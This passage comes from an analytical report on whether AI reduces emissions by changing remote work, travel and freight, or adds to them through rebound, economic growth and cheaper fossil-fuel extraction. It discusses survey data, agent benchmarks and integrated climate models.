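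Other responses would take longer to appear than any of these trials lasted. Cheaper freight could change where firms build warehouses, and households that share one self-driving car might own fewer vehicles. In Sacramento, the use of second cars fell by 53 per cent. Nobody moved house because they had a chauffeur for a week, but someone who could always work or sleep in the car might well move farther from the office. Commuting two days a week from a home 40 miles away, she would travel 160 miles a week, compared with 100 for someone who commutes five days a week from ten miles away. If the car also went home while she worked, to avoid parking charges, and returned to collect her, it would drive 320 miles a week.

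## Whether AI use has changed remote work, travel or regional emissions

Savings from avoided journeys count towards the offset only if AI caused them, and there is little direct evidence on whether it has. Researchers have good data on where people work and what AI agents can do, and some regional emissions statistics, but hardly anyone collected this information to find out whether AI changes travel.

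### Ways AI could add or remove journeys

AI could make remote teams easier to run. Software that writes minutes, translates calls and tracks projects removes some of the reasons managers give for wanting staff in the office. But AI could also do the team's work itself, leaving no employees to work remotely.

AI could also either reduce or increase business travel. An employee who reads an AI summary of a meeting can skip it, but this saves fuel only if she would have travelled specially to attend. An AI assistant that compares fares, books hotels and handles missed connections makes travel cheaper and easier to arrange, which could lead to more trips.

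A small effect on leisure travel can outweigh a larger one on business travel, because more people fly for leisure. If 10 of every 100 passengers fly for business and AI keeps 5 per cent of them at home, that removes 0.5 trips. If easier booking leads the other 90 to fly 1 per cent more, that adds 0.9 trips. Both percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to find.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from trade in goods. Fortune (2026) describes research from about a decade ago in which an early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. Those extra exports required shipping, so this is a fairly clear case of complementarity. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that something similar may now be happening with labour, since firms can hire across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle.

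### Remote work in the United States through 2026

If AI made remote work easier, people should be working at home more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, or employers should at least be planning for it. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, found neither. Their monthly survey asks Americans where they worked on each day of the previous week. In July 2026 about 26 per cent of full paid days were days at home. Over the year to August, 12 per cent of full-time employees were fully remote, 26 per cent were hybrid and 62 per cent were on site all week. (The 13.3 per cent that GAO gives for 2024 is lower because it counts people who work mainly at home, which leaves out many hybrid workers.)

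The table shows the percentage of full paid days that people worked at home. The 2026 figures cover only part of the year.

| Education | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | Change since 2022, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31.4 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 19.1 | −1.2 |
| 1 to 3 years of college | 39.0 | 27.6 | 25.1 | 23.1 | −4.5 |
| Four-year degree | 54.5 | 37.2 | 33.8 | 30.8 | −6.4 |
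| Graduate degree | 59.0 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 32.7 | −6.8 |

Barrero and colleagues describe these patterns as stabilising since about 2023. That slightly overstates the stability, because the remote-work share for people with a four-year degree has dropped another four percentage points since then. The fall has been largest among graduates, who do much of the office work that AI could help with. This does not mean AI caused the fall, since offices were still filling up again in 2022 and graduates had more remote days to lose. But there is no visible increase in remote work from AI either.

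AI would have to be responsible for a large share of remote work to offset its own emissions. Xie and colleagues estimate that American AI data centres emitted 14.2 million tonnes in 2024. If each day worked at home saves 5.5 kilograms, offsetting that takes about 2.6 billion extra remote days a year. Roughly 160 million Americans work 230 days each, or about 37 billion days in total, so AI would have to account for 7 percentage points of the 26 percent of working days now done remotely. Offsetting the 50.1 million tonnes projected for 2030 would take 25 points, or nearly all of today's remote work.

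AI could have added seven percentage points to remote work among graduates unnoticed only if remote work would otherwise have fallen about twice as far since 2022 as it did. A one-point effect could go unnoticed because the survey is noisy. The monthly figures in *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) were 27.3 per cent in December 2025, 24.5 in January and 26.9 in March. The March rise coincided with the jump in petrol prices, but the December figure was higher, before the oil crisis began. The fully remote share also rose in March, to 13.3 per cent, then fell to 10.2 in April, according to *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026).

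Employers' plans may be a better place to look for an effect of AI. They allow for around 1.3 to 1.5 days at home a week, and have roughly matched what people do since mid-2022. Employees with experience of remote work would like about half a day more, and so far that gap has not closed. Nilles complained in the 1970s that managers were the obstacle, and they still seem to be. If AI changed their minds and half of all workers got the extra half day, the share of days at home would rise by five points, which would offset about 10 million tonnes by the same arithmetic.

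The survey also found that hybrid workers use generative AI the most and fully on-site workers use it the least. This does not show that AI makes hybrid work possible, because earnings follow the same pattern. Hybrid workers are often well-paid professionals who would use AI wherever they worked, while many on-site workers are nurses, cooks or drivers, whose jobs involve less of the writing and analysis that chatbots do.

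### Remote work as a cause of AI adoption

Remote work may also lead firms to use more AI. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) studied whether American firms that took up remote work during the pandemic later adopted more generative AI. Using nearly all US online job postings from January 2017 to September 2024, he counted how many offered remote or hybrid work and how many mentioned generative AI.

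Simply comparing firms with and without remote work would mislead, because a modern, well-run firm may adopt both remote work and AI early. Schubert therefore used an instrumental variable, something that pushes firms towards remote work but should not otherwise affect their use of AI. His main one is pressure from other employers. An insurer that competes for staff with software companies may have to offer remote jobs to keep its analysts, whereas a similar insurer surrounded by hospitals and factories does not.

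He estimates that a 10-percentage-point rise in remote hiring in 2021–2022 raised the share of postings that mention generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 percentage points. The effect was 0.7 points when he compared occupations within the same firm. He argues that remote work led firms to invest in cloud systems, data and security, and to hire technical staff and managers, all of which later made AI cheaper to introduce.

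The instrument may be flawed because the insurer near software companies may also learn about AI from them. Schubert controls for firms' earlier technology hiring and for how well AI suits their work, and he gets similar results with a different instrument, the length of commutes in the places where a firm hired before the pandemic. These checks reduce the concern, but long commutes are also typical of big cities with many technology firms. Job postings also don't capture employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone, and the data end before AI agents became common.

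If Schubert is right, remote work has created some demand for AI computing. The extra emissions would reduce the savings from remote work, though a figure of four postings in a thousand suggests the amount is small. His result could also explain why AI users are so often hybrid workers, even if AI didn't cause any of them to work from home.

The effect was substantially larger at firms with return-to-office rules. Schubert takes such rules as a sign that a firm found remote work unproductive, and suggests that these firms use automation to avoid this problem. Such a firm might recall half of a remote team and give the other half's work to AI, which would increase both computing and commuting. But he groups firms that require one day a week in the office with those that require five. His estimates also do not show whether AI led any firm to introduce a rule.

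Schubert believes this is the first study to link remote work directly to the adoption of generative AI. To support the offset argument, a study would have to show the reverse, that adopting AI leads to more remote work. A large employer could test this by giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams, letting each team's manager set attendance rules, and recording how often people came in.

### Freelance projects that AI can complete alone

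There is much better evidence that AI can do remote work itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly past jobs bought from freelancers on Upwork, including animations, product designs, floor plans and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the client's files and a professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

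In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a best result of 15.8 per cent, from Anthropic's model Fable 5. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3 per cent for that successor model, released in November 2026, compared with 21.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

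This does not mean that AI can do two fifths of remote jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people or waiting to see results, and most office jobs include plenty of both. The projects also cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from her workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

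The index covers work that people already do remotely, so automating it probably wouldn't reduce emissions from car journeys. For example, an agent that redraws a floor plan replaces someone who would probably have drawn it at home.

The computing could well use more energy than it saves. A 50-watt laptop running for 11.5 hours uses 0.58 kilowatt-hours, about as much as four agent tasks at Bahi's central estimate. The Center for AI Safety allowed its agents up to 24 hours and $50 to $150 of computing per project, with a second agent checking the work and sending it back for revision. That is probably much more computing than four ordinary tasks need. The comparison is rough because a designer rendering 3D images needs a more powerful machine than a laptop.

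The work agents can do also differs from the work clients pay them to do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in that result. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), however, found that job postings subsequently grew more slowly at firms with greater exposure to AI agents, even after accounting for their exposure to AI in general. Slower growth in postings may mean less commuting than otherwise, but only if the unadvertised jobs would have been on site.

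### Call centres

Customer support is another job that people do in an office or at home. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter in data going back to 2009.

The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Timing alone is weak evidence that chatbots caused it, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two had moved together before ChatGPT. Afterwards, call centres stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Other explanations remain possible, such as better websites that let customers solve problems without phoning.

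The Philippines seems to be a counterexample. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. That total includes information technology and back-office work, so it could grow even if call centres did not. Work may also be moving there from richer countries, as Harrington's remark about language suggests. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, thinks AI's weaknesses will keep human agents in work.

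If AI does move a support job from Ohio to Manila, the change in commuting emissions depends on whether and how each worker commutes. Emissions fall if the American drove to a call centre and her Filipino replacement takes a bus, but rise if she worked at home and the replacement travels to an office.

### Commuting after AI takes over a job

The emissions avoided by replacing a worker depend on where she worked before and what she does next. The table includes only the earlier ten-mile commute, which emits 6.4 kilograms per round trip.

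| Before | Afterwards | Change in commuting emissions, kilograms a week |
|---|---|---|
| Works at home | Out of work | 0 |
| Works at home | Drives to a new job five days a week | +32 |
| Drives to the office three days a week | Out of work | −19 |
| Drives to the office five days a week | Out of work | −32 |
| Drives to the office five days a week | Drives just as far to a new job | 0 |

Replacing home workers can therefore increase commuting if they move to jobs outside the home, such as shop work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent moved into better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Revelio Labs does not report how many of the old or new jobs were remote.

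Someone who loses her job to AI goes on using energy even if she finds no other work, so the method that Tomlinson and colleagues used to compare AI with human writers would greatly overstate the emissions saved. If she emits 15 tonnes a year and works 2,080 hours, the method would give a saving of about 3.6 tonnes a year, whereas the laptop she stops using accounts for about 40 kilograms.

She will have less money, so she will probably buy less and fly less. But her employer will keep her old salary as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices, and somebody else will spend it. Whether total emissions fall depends on what those people buy. Even if emissions fall, few people would want to count her lost income as a climate benefit of AI.

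### Emissions in 722 American commuting zones

Researchers can compare total emissions in places where digital work grew quickly with those where it grew slowly, instead of following particular trips or jobs. *Data, power and emissions*, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, does this for 722 US commuting zones (groups of counties where most people both live and work) between 2002 and 2022. Its emissions data cover carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels, by sector and location, so the totals should include petrol burned on local roads and reflect any savings from avoided commutes.

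They measure the spread of AI by the growth of employment in data-intensive occupations, such as software developers, data scientists and systems analysts. A thriving city might attract these workers and burn more fuel for unrelated reasons, so instead of using the actual growth in these jobs, they predict it from the industries each zone specialised in historically and how fast data-intensive jobs grew in those industries nationally. If these jobs grew nationally by 2 per cent of employment in banking and 0.2 per cent in farming, the predicted growth for a zone with half its workers in each would be 1.1 per cent, regardless of how many such workers its own firms hired.

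Emissions fell by 16 per cent in the average zone over the period. Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculate that the fall would have been 37 per cent larger in a zone with no growth of AI, which taken literally means a fall of about 22 per cent. They divide the effect of AI into three parts: scale (how much the zone produces), composition (which industries produce it) and technique (emissions per unit of output within each industry).

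The invented town below follows the pattern they found. Its output starts at $1 billion, half from factories that emit 0.4 kilograms per dollar and half from offices that emit 0.1. Software firms then arrive, output grows by 20 per cent, and the factories' share falls to 45 per cent.

| Step | Emissions, tonnes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 250,000 | |
| Output grows by 20 per cent (scale) | 300,000 | +50,000 |
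| Offices grow faster than factories (composition) | 282,000 | −18,000 |
| Dirtier electricity adds 5 per cent per dollar (technique) | 296,100 | +14,100 |

In the real data, too, scale mattered most. Zones more exposed to AI attracted workers and firms, produced more and used more energy. The shift in industries lowered emissions modestly. Electricity generation became more carbon-intensive, with a larger share from non-renewable sources. That share can rise without a fall in renewable output if gas plants meet all the new demand. In a separate analysis of 11,500 power plants, those closer to data centres emitted more and relied more on non-renewable energy. This could be because data centres need steady power, as Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue, or because developers choose sites near large fossil-fuel plants.

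The result is harder to apply to the whole country because scale plays an important part in it. If a software company moves from Cleveland to Austin, emissions rise in Austin and fall in Cleveland, and a comparison of the two shows AI raising emissions even if the national total stays the same. Bonfiglioli and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the 37 per cent as what would have happened without AI. Their prediction method also has a weakness, because the industries that hired the most developers may have boomed for other reasons, in which case the places that depended on them would have grown anyway.

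The bigger problem is that these findings may not be about AI in today's sense. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of the period. The measure tracks the growth of computing work in general, because it counts people who build and run software rather than people who use AI. A bank that hires systems analysts to look after its payroll counts as adopting AI, while a law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot does not. The measure could even fall as AI use rises, because a firm that needs fewer developers thanks to coding agents would appear to have cut back on AI.

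Bonfiglioli and colleagues acknowledge that their data predate the generative AI boom. They expect the next wave to have larger short-run effects because large language models need much more energy than earlier software. A larger effect through power plants is plausible, since a data centre needs steady electricity whatever its workload. It is less clear that the scale effect will grow, because it came from local hiring. An office in Ohio can use a model that runs in Texas without hiring anyone, and the emissions will appear in Texas.

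### Digitalisation and energy use in 31 rich countries

*From twin transition to twice the burden?* (Hambye-Verbrugghen, Bianchini and Brockway, 2026) covers a longer period, examining energy use in 16 industries across 31 high-income countries from 1971 to 2019. Studying whole countries reduces the problem of firms moving from one city to another. The paper also allows for the quality of energy by using "useful exergy", the part of the energy that does the intended job. A petrol engine, for example, turns only perhaps a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion.

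Like Bonfiglioli and colleagues, they split changes into scale, the mix of industries and technical improvement. The main driver of energy use was growth in value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the goods and services it buys. Digitalisation alone did not fully explain the trends, but in highly digital industries it was strongly associated with growth in value added, and they conclude that it amplified energy use.

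A decomposition like this cannot establish causes. Suppose an industry doubles its output while its energy use per unit falls by 40 per cent. Total energy use rises by 20 per cent, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The method assigns the doubling to scale and the 40 per cent fall to technique. If the same software both saved the energy and doubled sales by making the product cheaper, the growth is rebound, but the method would give the same result if the growth had nothing to do with software. Industries may also become more digital because they are growing and can afford new equipment.

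The study is still useful for showing that the hoped-for growth of digital industries without more energy use did not happen in these countries over five decades. It is less relevant to remote work because its data end in 2019, before most people had tried working from home, and cover industries rather than households. The data would therefore miss both the petrol that home workers save and the gas they burn for heating.

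## Models of AI's effect on the energy use of whole economies

Statistics on regions and industries cover the past, so researchers project AI's effect on emissions with models that combine what it might do in power stations, factories, farms and vehicles. In the most favourable estimate, AI avoids 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, while in a model of cheaper oil and gas production it adds as much as 1.8 billion. Avoided journeys account for very little of the savings in the favourable estimates.

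### Estimates of a net saving

In its Widespread Adoption Case, the IEA estimates that existing AI applications would avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if industry, transport operators and building owners everywhere adopted them. That is 4 per cent of current global emissions from burning fuel. It is also four times the data-centre emissions in the agency's main projection for 2035, and three times those in its fastest-growth projection.

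The savings come from running equipment better. The IEA's examples include a better fuel mix in cement making, which improves energy efficiency by more than 2 per cent, and smarter control of heating and ventilation, which saves around 10 per cent of a building's energy. In transport, better routes and smoother driving save 5 to 10 per cent. None of these examples involves avoided travel. The earlier estimate was that three extra remote days a week worldwide would save 94 million tonnes before any rebound, which is 7 per cent of the IEA's total.

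The 1,400 million tonnes is an estimate of possible savings rather than a forecast. The agency warns that there is "no momentum" that would ensure the adoption this estimate assumes, and that the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Many firms lack the data, skills or digital equipment, and regulation and habit hold others back. The agency adds that rebound could cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars draw people away from public transport.

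*Green and intelligent* (2025), by Stern, Romani and colleagues at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, gives a much larger figure. It covers three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases.

| Sector | What AI changes | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Wind and solar plants produce up to 20 per cent more from the same capacity | 1.8 |
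| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18 to 50 per cent of the market, up from 8 to 14 per cent without AI | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared rides and more electric cars | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2 to 5.4 |

To estimate how many people would switch to alternative proteins or electric cars, Stern and colleagues used a five-step scale to rate how affordable, attractive and accessible each product is. They combined the ratings into a score and read the market share off an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. They then raised the ratings to allow for AI, which might, for example, find proteins with better taste and texture. On the steep part of the curve, one step on the scale can raise the market share a lot, so the result is sensitive to judgements about what AI will achieve. The underlying data are not public.

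The paper weighs these savings against 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions from the electricity used by data centres. The upper figure is more than three times the emissions in the IEA's fastest projection, so the paper has not understated them. Even without any savings from meat and dairy, the remaining savings of 2.3 billion tonnes would exceed that upper figure. The net saving depends much more on the power sector. The 20 per cent gain there looks optimistic for solar panels, because better forecasts can reduce the electricity that a grid turns away but can't increase the sunlight that panels receive.

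Vehicles account for only 11 to 16 per cent of the total, and most of that comes from shared rides. The favourable estimates for shared rides come from simulations. The total does not include remote work.

Stern and colleagues acknowledge that they left out rebound and any effect of AI on high-emitting activities. They argue that some rebound could be positive, for example if AI frees up energy to run carbon capture. They also criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft with PwC and by Google with BCG, because companies that sell AI produced them and did not disclose all their methods. Their own range is still close to Google and BCG's range of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes by 2030.

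### How growth could cancel the saving

If every application in the IEA's case were adopted, they would save 1,400 million tonnes of emissions. Rebound would have to erase 75 per cent of those savings before data-centre emissions of 350 million tonnes cancelled the rest. Published estimates of economy-wide rebound fall both above and below 75 per cent. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* cites a long-run rebound of 38 per cent for innovations in the oil industry, which would leave about 870 million tonnes of savings, and one of 87 per cent for energy efficiency in Spain, which would leave about 180 million.

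Economic growth can also cancel AI's emissions savings. After subtracting data-centre emissions, the IEA's case saves 1,050 million tonnes, or 3 per cent of today's emissions from burning fuel. By the break-even formula, that saving disappears if AI also makes the world economy 3.1 per cent larger and emissions rise in proportion. He and colleagues cite an optimistic range from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.5 to 2.5 per cent over a decade. If Acemoglu is right, full adoption would still bring a net saving in 2035. But AI has improved considerably since he made the estimate, and many other economists expect more growth.

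John Sterman, a professor at MIT, tested a much larger boost to economic output in En-ROADS, a climate simulator he helped develop. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that Sterman assumed AI would eventually raise world output by 25 per cent and governments would adopt no new climate policies. Expected warming in 2100 rose from 3.3 to 3.6 degrees Celsius. Emissions from AI and data centres added only about a tenth of a degree, and making AI more energy-efficient hardly changed the outcome.

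Sterman's favourite illustration is an electric car that saves its owner several thousand dollars a year. When he asks executives how they would spend the money, they often mention a family trip to Disney World. By the figures used earlier, switching a ten-mile commute from petrol to electricity cuts emissions by about 0.9 tonnes a year, less than a return flight across the Atlantic emits per passenger.

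He also tested a technical breakthrough in which ideas from AI halve the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also replaced wind and solar plants, so the climate benefit was negligible. This result covers one simulated technology, and cheaper zero-emission steel or cement might do more because they would displace fewer clean alternatives.

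Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a "carbon debt" that arises because AI's emissions are rising now while most of its savings will come later. If AI added 100 million tonnes a year for ten years and then avoided 100 million a year for the next ten, total emissions would end up unchanged, but the planet would have been warmer in the meantime, and ice that had melted would not come back.

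These results assume that AI will raise output by 25 per cent, and show how much that would harm the climate without stronger climate policy.

A model that includes both economic growth and emissions savings gives a similar result. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, by Ye, Tol and Wang, adds AI to DICE, a standard model in which a larger economy emits more and the resulting warming reduces output. It assumes that AI applications would cut emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, about midway between the estimates from the IEA and from Stern and colleagues. In the slower case, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per head grows by 2.1 per cent a year in 2100 instead of 1.8. In the faster case, AI acts like a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1 per cent.

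| | Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | Extra warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 61.8 | |
| Slower case | 76.2 | 0.1 degrees |
| Faster case | 111.1 | 0.8 degrees |

In the slower case, emissions rise by a net 14.4 billion tonnes. Growth adds 12.8 billion and computing adds 9.9 billion, which implies that AI applications save about 8.3 billion. The computing figure is hard to believe, since it is more than a quarter of the world's current emissions from burning fuel. It results partly from the high starting figure of 220 million tonnes, which describes all data centres around 2020. If computing emitted a tenth as much, the net increase would be about 5.5 billion tonnes.

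Ye and colleagues also calculated that the applications would have to cut the emissions from each unit of economic activity by about 28 per cent in the slower case and 90 per cent in the faster one to offset the emissions that AI adds through computing and growth.

### Energy use in American offices, factories and freight

Growth in the whole economy is an imprecise guide to energy use, because an extra dollar of legal advice takes less energy than an extra dollar of steel. He and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for American commercial buildings, manufacturing and commercial transport, which together use 35.9 quadrillion British thermal units (Q) of energy a year. One Q is about 293 TWh, and American data centres used about 0.6 Q in 2023.

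One model assigns each occupation to the sector where its work takes place, so a financial analyst belongs to commercial buildings and a lorry driver to transport. Published scores for each occupation give the share of its tasks that AI could perform or speed up. The average share across workers is 62 per cent in commercial buildings, 24 per cent in industry and 33 per cent in transport. Multiplying each sector's share by its energy use gives a total of 12.1 Q of energy that AI could affect.

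This step is crude because, if AI could help with half of what a firm's accountants do, the method treats half the energy used in their building as open to change. He and his colleagues also tried giving office workers much less weight, reasoning that they have little control over a building's energy use. This lowered the exposed energy to 8.8 Q but barely changed the net result, because industry and transport dominate it.

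They then split the exposed tasks into those AI would take over and those where it would assist a worker. They assumed that a takeover cuts the energy needed per unit of activity by 10 to 55 per cent and assistance by 3 to 15 per cent. Lower costs also increase activity, by 30 to 100 per cent for takeovers and 2 to 20 per cent for assistance.

Finally, He and colleagues multiplied this growth by a demand factor for each sector. For commercial buildings the factor is 0.3 to 0.7, because cheaper heating does not make firms want much more office space. For industry and transport it is 1.5 to 2.5, because customers buy more when goods and freight get cheaper. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 10,000 random combinations of these assumptions to see how widely the results varied.

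The cuts and growth rates in the table are based on the average value of each assumption. They nearly reproduce the published results in the last two rows.

| | Commercial buildings | Industry | Commercial transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed energy, Q | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Cut in energy per unit of activity | 15 per cent | 17 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Growth in activity | 12 per cent | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |
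| Change in exposed energy | −5 per cent | +29 per cent | +34 per cent |
| Published median, Q | −0.22 | +1.25 | +1.12 |
| Published 90 per cent range, Q | −0.50 to +0.08 | +0.49 to +2.19 | +0.40 to +2.02 |

The total increase is 2.16 Q (range 0.52 to 4.12), which is between three and four times the electricity used by American data centres. Energy use in industry and transport rose in more than 99 per cent of the draws. He and colleagues point out that this percentage measures how well the result holds up across their assumptions, not how probable it is.

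The efficiency gains in the three sectors are similar, so the demand factors determine whether energy use rises or falls. The break-even value is about 0.8, which is above the whole range assumed for commercial buildings and below the whole range for industry and transport. If all three sectors had the factor of 0.5 that the model uses for commercial buildings, AI would save about 0.7 Q instead of adding 2.2 Q.

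Nobody has measured these responses for AI, so He and colleagues took estimates from older research on other technologies. They cite a rebound of 55 per cent in manufacturing and about 32 per cent in road transport, along with studies of ride-hailing and self-driving cars. Applying the two percentages directly to the efficiency gains in the table would give savings of about 0.35 Q in industry and 0.48 Q in transport.

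The increases appear because the model treats the published rebound as growth in activity and then roughly doubles it. Correcting the first step lowers the total to 1.08 Q. The doubling may be partly justified, since AI can save wages as well as fuel, and the freight example showed how strongly that could increase demand. But the size of the factor is a judgement, and the same manufacturing study supports both the starting figure and the factor, so the model may count the same response twice.

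The headline result also assumes full adoption, but so far people use AI mostly in offices. He and colleagues put the energy exposed to current use at 1.39 Q, of which 1.14 Q is in commercial buildings. Applying their results per unit of exposed energy to that pattern gives a saving of 0.06 Q in commercial buildings and increases of 0.05 Q in industry and 0.02 Q in transport, so the net effect is close to zero.

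The model omits personal cars, which use another 14.6 Q, and so leaves out most of the travel that remote work could replace. The IEA's saving of 2 to 6 per cent from three extra remote days would come to 0.3 to 0.9 Q, which would be significant compared with data centres' energy use if AI were the reason people stayed at home. But if a tenth of American driving grew by 60 per cent, as driving did in the Sacramento trial, cars would use about 0.9 Q more.

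He and colleagues do not model emissions either, and the increase is smaller relative to data centres when measured in carbon dioxide instead of energy. A Q of natural gas releases about 53 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a Q of diesel about 74 million, and a Q of average American electricity about 113 million. If the extra energy in industry is gas, the extra energy in transport is diesel, and the saving in buildings is half gas and half electricity, the total increase is about 130 million tonnes. Data centres using 0.6 Q emit about 68 million tonnes, so the increase is about twice their emissions, compared with three to four times their energy use.

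### Passenger travel in long-run scenarios

Wilson, Krey and colleagues (2026) include personal travel in their global model in *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*. They compare a reference future with four scenarios to 2050. Digital technology, including AI, supports climate goals in two of these scenarios and works against them in the other two, and each pair has a cautious version and an extreme one. They ran all the scenarios under current climate policy and again under policies strong enough to limit warming to two degrees.

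The scenarios raise or lower energy demand in each sector. In Wilson and colleagues' examples for 2050, lorries in central and eastern Europe use from 17 per cent less to 17 per cent more energy than in the reference future, while data centres and networks in western Europe use from 60 per cent less to 76 per cent more. The percentages for computing are larger, but they apply to a much smaller amount of energy.

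Wilson and colleagues conclude that the emission risks from digital and AI uses in transport and buildings are five times those from data centres and other infrastructure. Petrol and diesel passenger vehicles contribute most to the gap between the best and worst scenarios. In the worst case, ride-hailing and similar services make car travel so cheap and easy that people give up buses, walking and cycling. In the best case, cities organise shared electric transport. World electricity supply in 2050 is about twice as large in the worst case as in the best.

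These results depend on assumptions about what could happen, and the extreme scenarios were not assigned probabilities. The factor of five therefore compares how bad the outcome could be in each area. It would change under different assumptions, such as a smaller role for ride-hailing.

Wilson and colleagues write that telework and video calls do not displace travel where driving is easy and flying is cheap. The recovery of American driving since the pandemic fits that view, but the view goes too far as a general rule, because people in the English diaries who worked at home three or more days a week traveled less.

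They also argue that existing near-term assessments of AI are biased towards optimism, because these assessments fall on the favourable side of the range the model produces. They criticise the IEA's collection of AI case studies for relying on examples from industry and making little attempt to measure induced demand. This criticism is consistent with the earlier finding that studies report smaller benefits when they count rebound, but the two papers are not independent, because Coroama and Wilson worked on both. The criticism is slightly unfair to the IEA, which said that rebound could cancel its savings. The bias arises more when others quote the 1,400 million tonnes as a forecast.

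For *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a different team surveyed twelve specialists from universities, campaign groups, international organisations and technology companies on what AI might do by 2040. The columns below show the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of their estimates.

| AI's effect in 2040 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of passenger transport | −7 per cent | −27 per cent | −52 per cent |
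| Demand for passenger transport | −16 per cent | +22 per cent | +81 per cent |
| Demand for material goods | −16 per cent | +28 per cent | +87 per cent |
| Cost of renewable energy | −2 per cent | −16 per cent | −40 per cent |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +5 per cent | +11 per cent | +55 per cent |

A model of the world's energy system, run with combinations of these estimates, projected total carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 ranging from 1.4 per cent below to 11 per cent above those in a future without AI effects.

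At the low end of the twelve experts' estimates, AI replaces some travel, but the middle estimate is a 22 per cent increase. If emissions from the world's cars, now 3,100 million tonnes a year, rose by the same proportion, they would grow by about 680 million tonnes a year, nearly half of the IEA's potential saving from all uses of AI. Electric cars would reduce this figure, which is also uncertain because it rests on expert opinion rather than measured travel.

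### AI in oil and gas production

AI can also raise emissions by making fossil fuels cheaper to produce. Processing a three-dimensional survey of underground rock used to take a year and can now take about two weeks, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that in the United States AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells by roughly 30 per cent and increase recoverable oil by 8 to 20 per cent.

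Holly and Will Alpine, who left Microsoft to campaign against this use of AI, estimated its effect on emissions with Maksym Chepeliev, an economist at Purdue University, and Nathan Geldner, an independent researcher. They used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. They entered estimates of how much AI raises productivity in fossil fuels, renewables and other parts of the energy system.

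A single deal shows why such models are needed. In 2019, Microsoft and ExxonMobil said their partnership could raise oil production by as much as 50,000 barrels a day, according to Atkin (2026) in *AI’s climate problem is worse than we thought*. At 0.38 tonnes a barrel, burning that oil would release about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But more supply lowers the price of oil, and other producers may then pump less. If they cut two barrels for every three that ExxonMobil adds, the net increase in emissions is only a third as large, or about 2.3 million tonnes a year.

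Allowing for such responses, the Alpines and their colleagues found that AI would add 470 to 1,800 million tonnes a year worldwide, or 1.2 to 4.8 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2024. They estimated that this was 3.3 to 13.3 times the emissions of data centres, which implies that data centres emit about 140 million tonnes. With the IEA figure of 180 million used earlier, the increase would be 2.6 to 10 times data centre emissions. Across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI brought no productivity gains in fossil fuels, according to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026).

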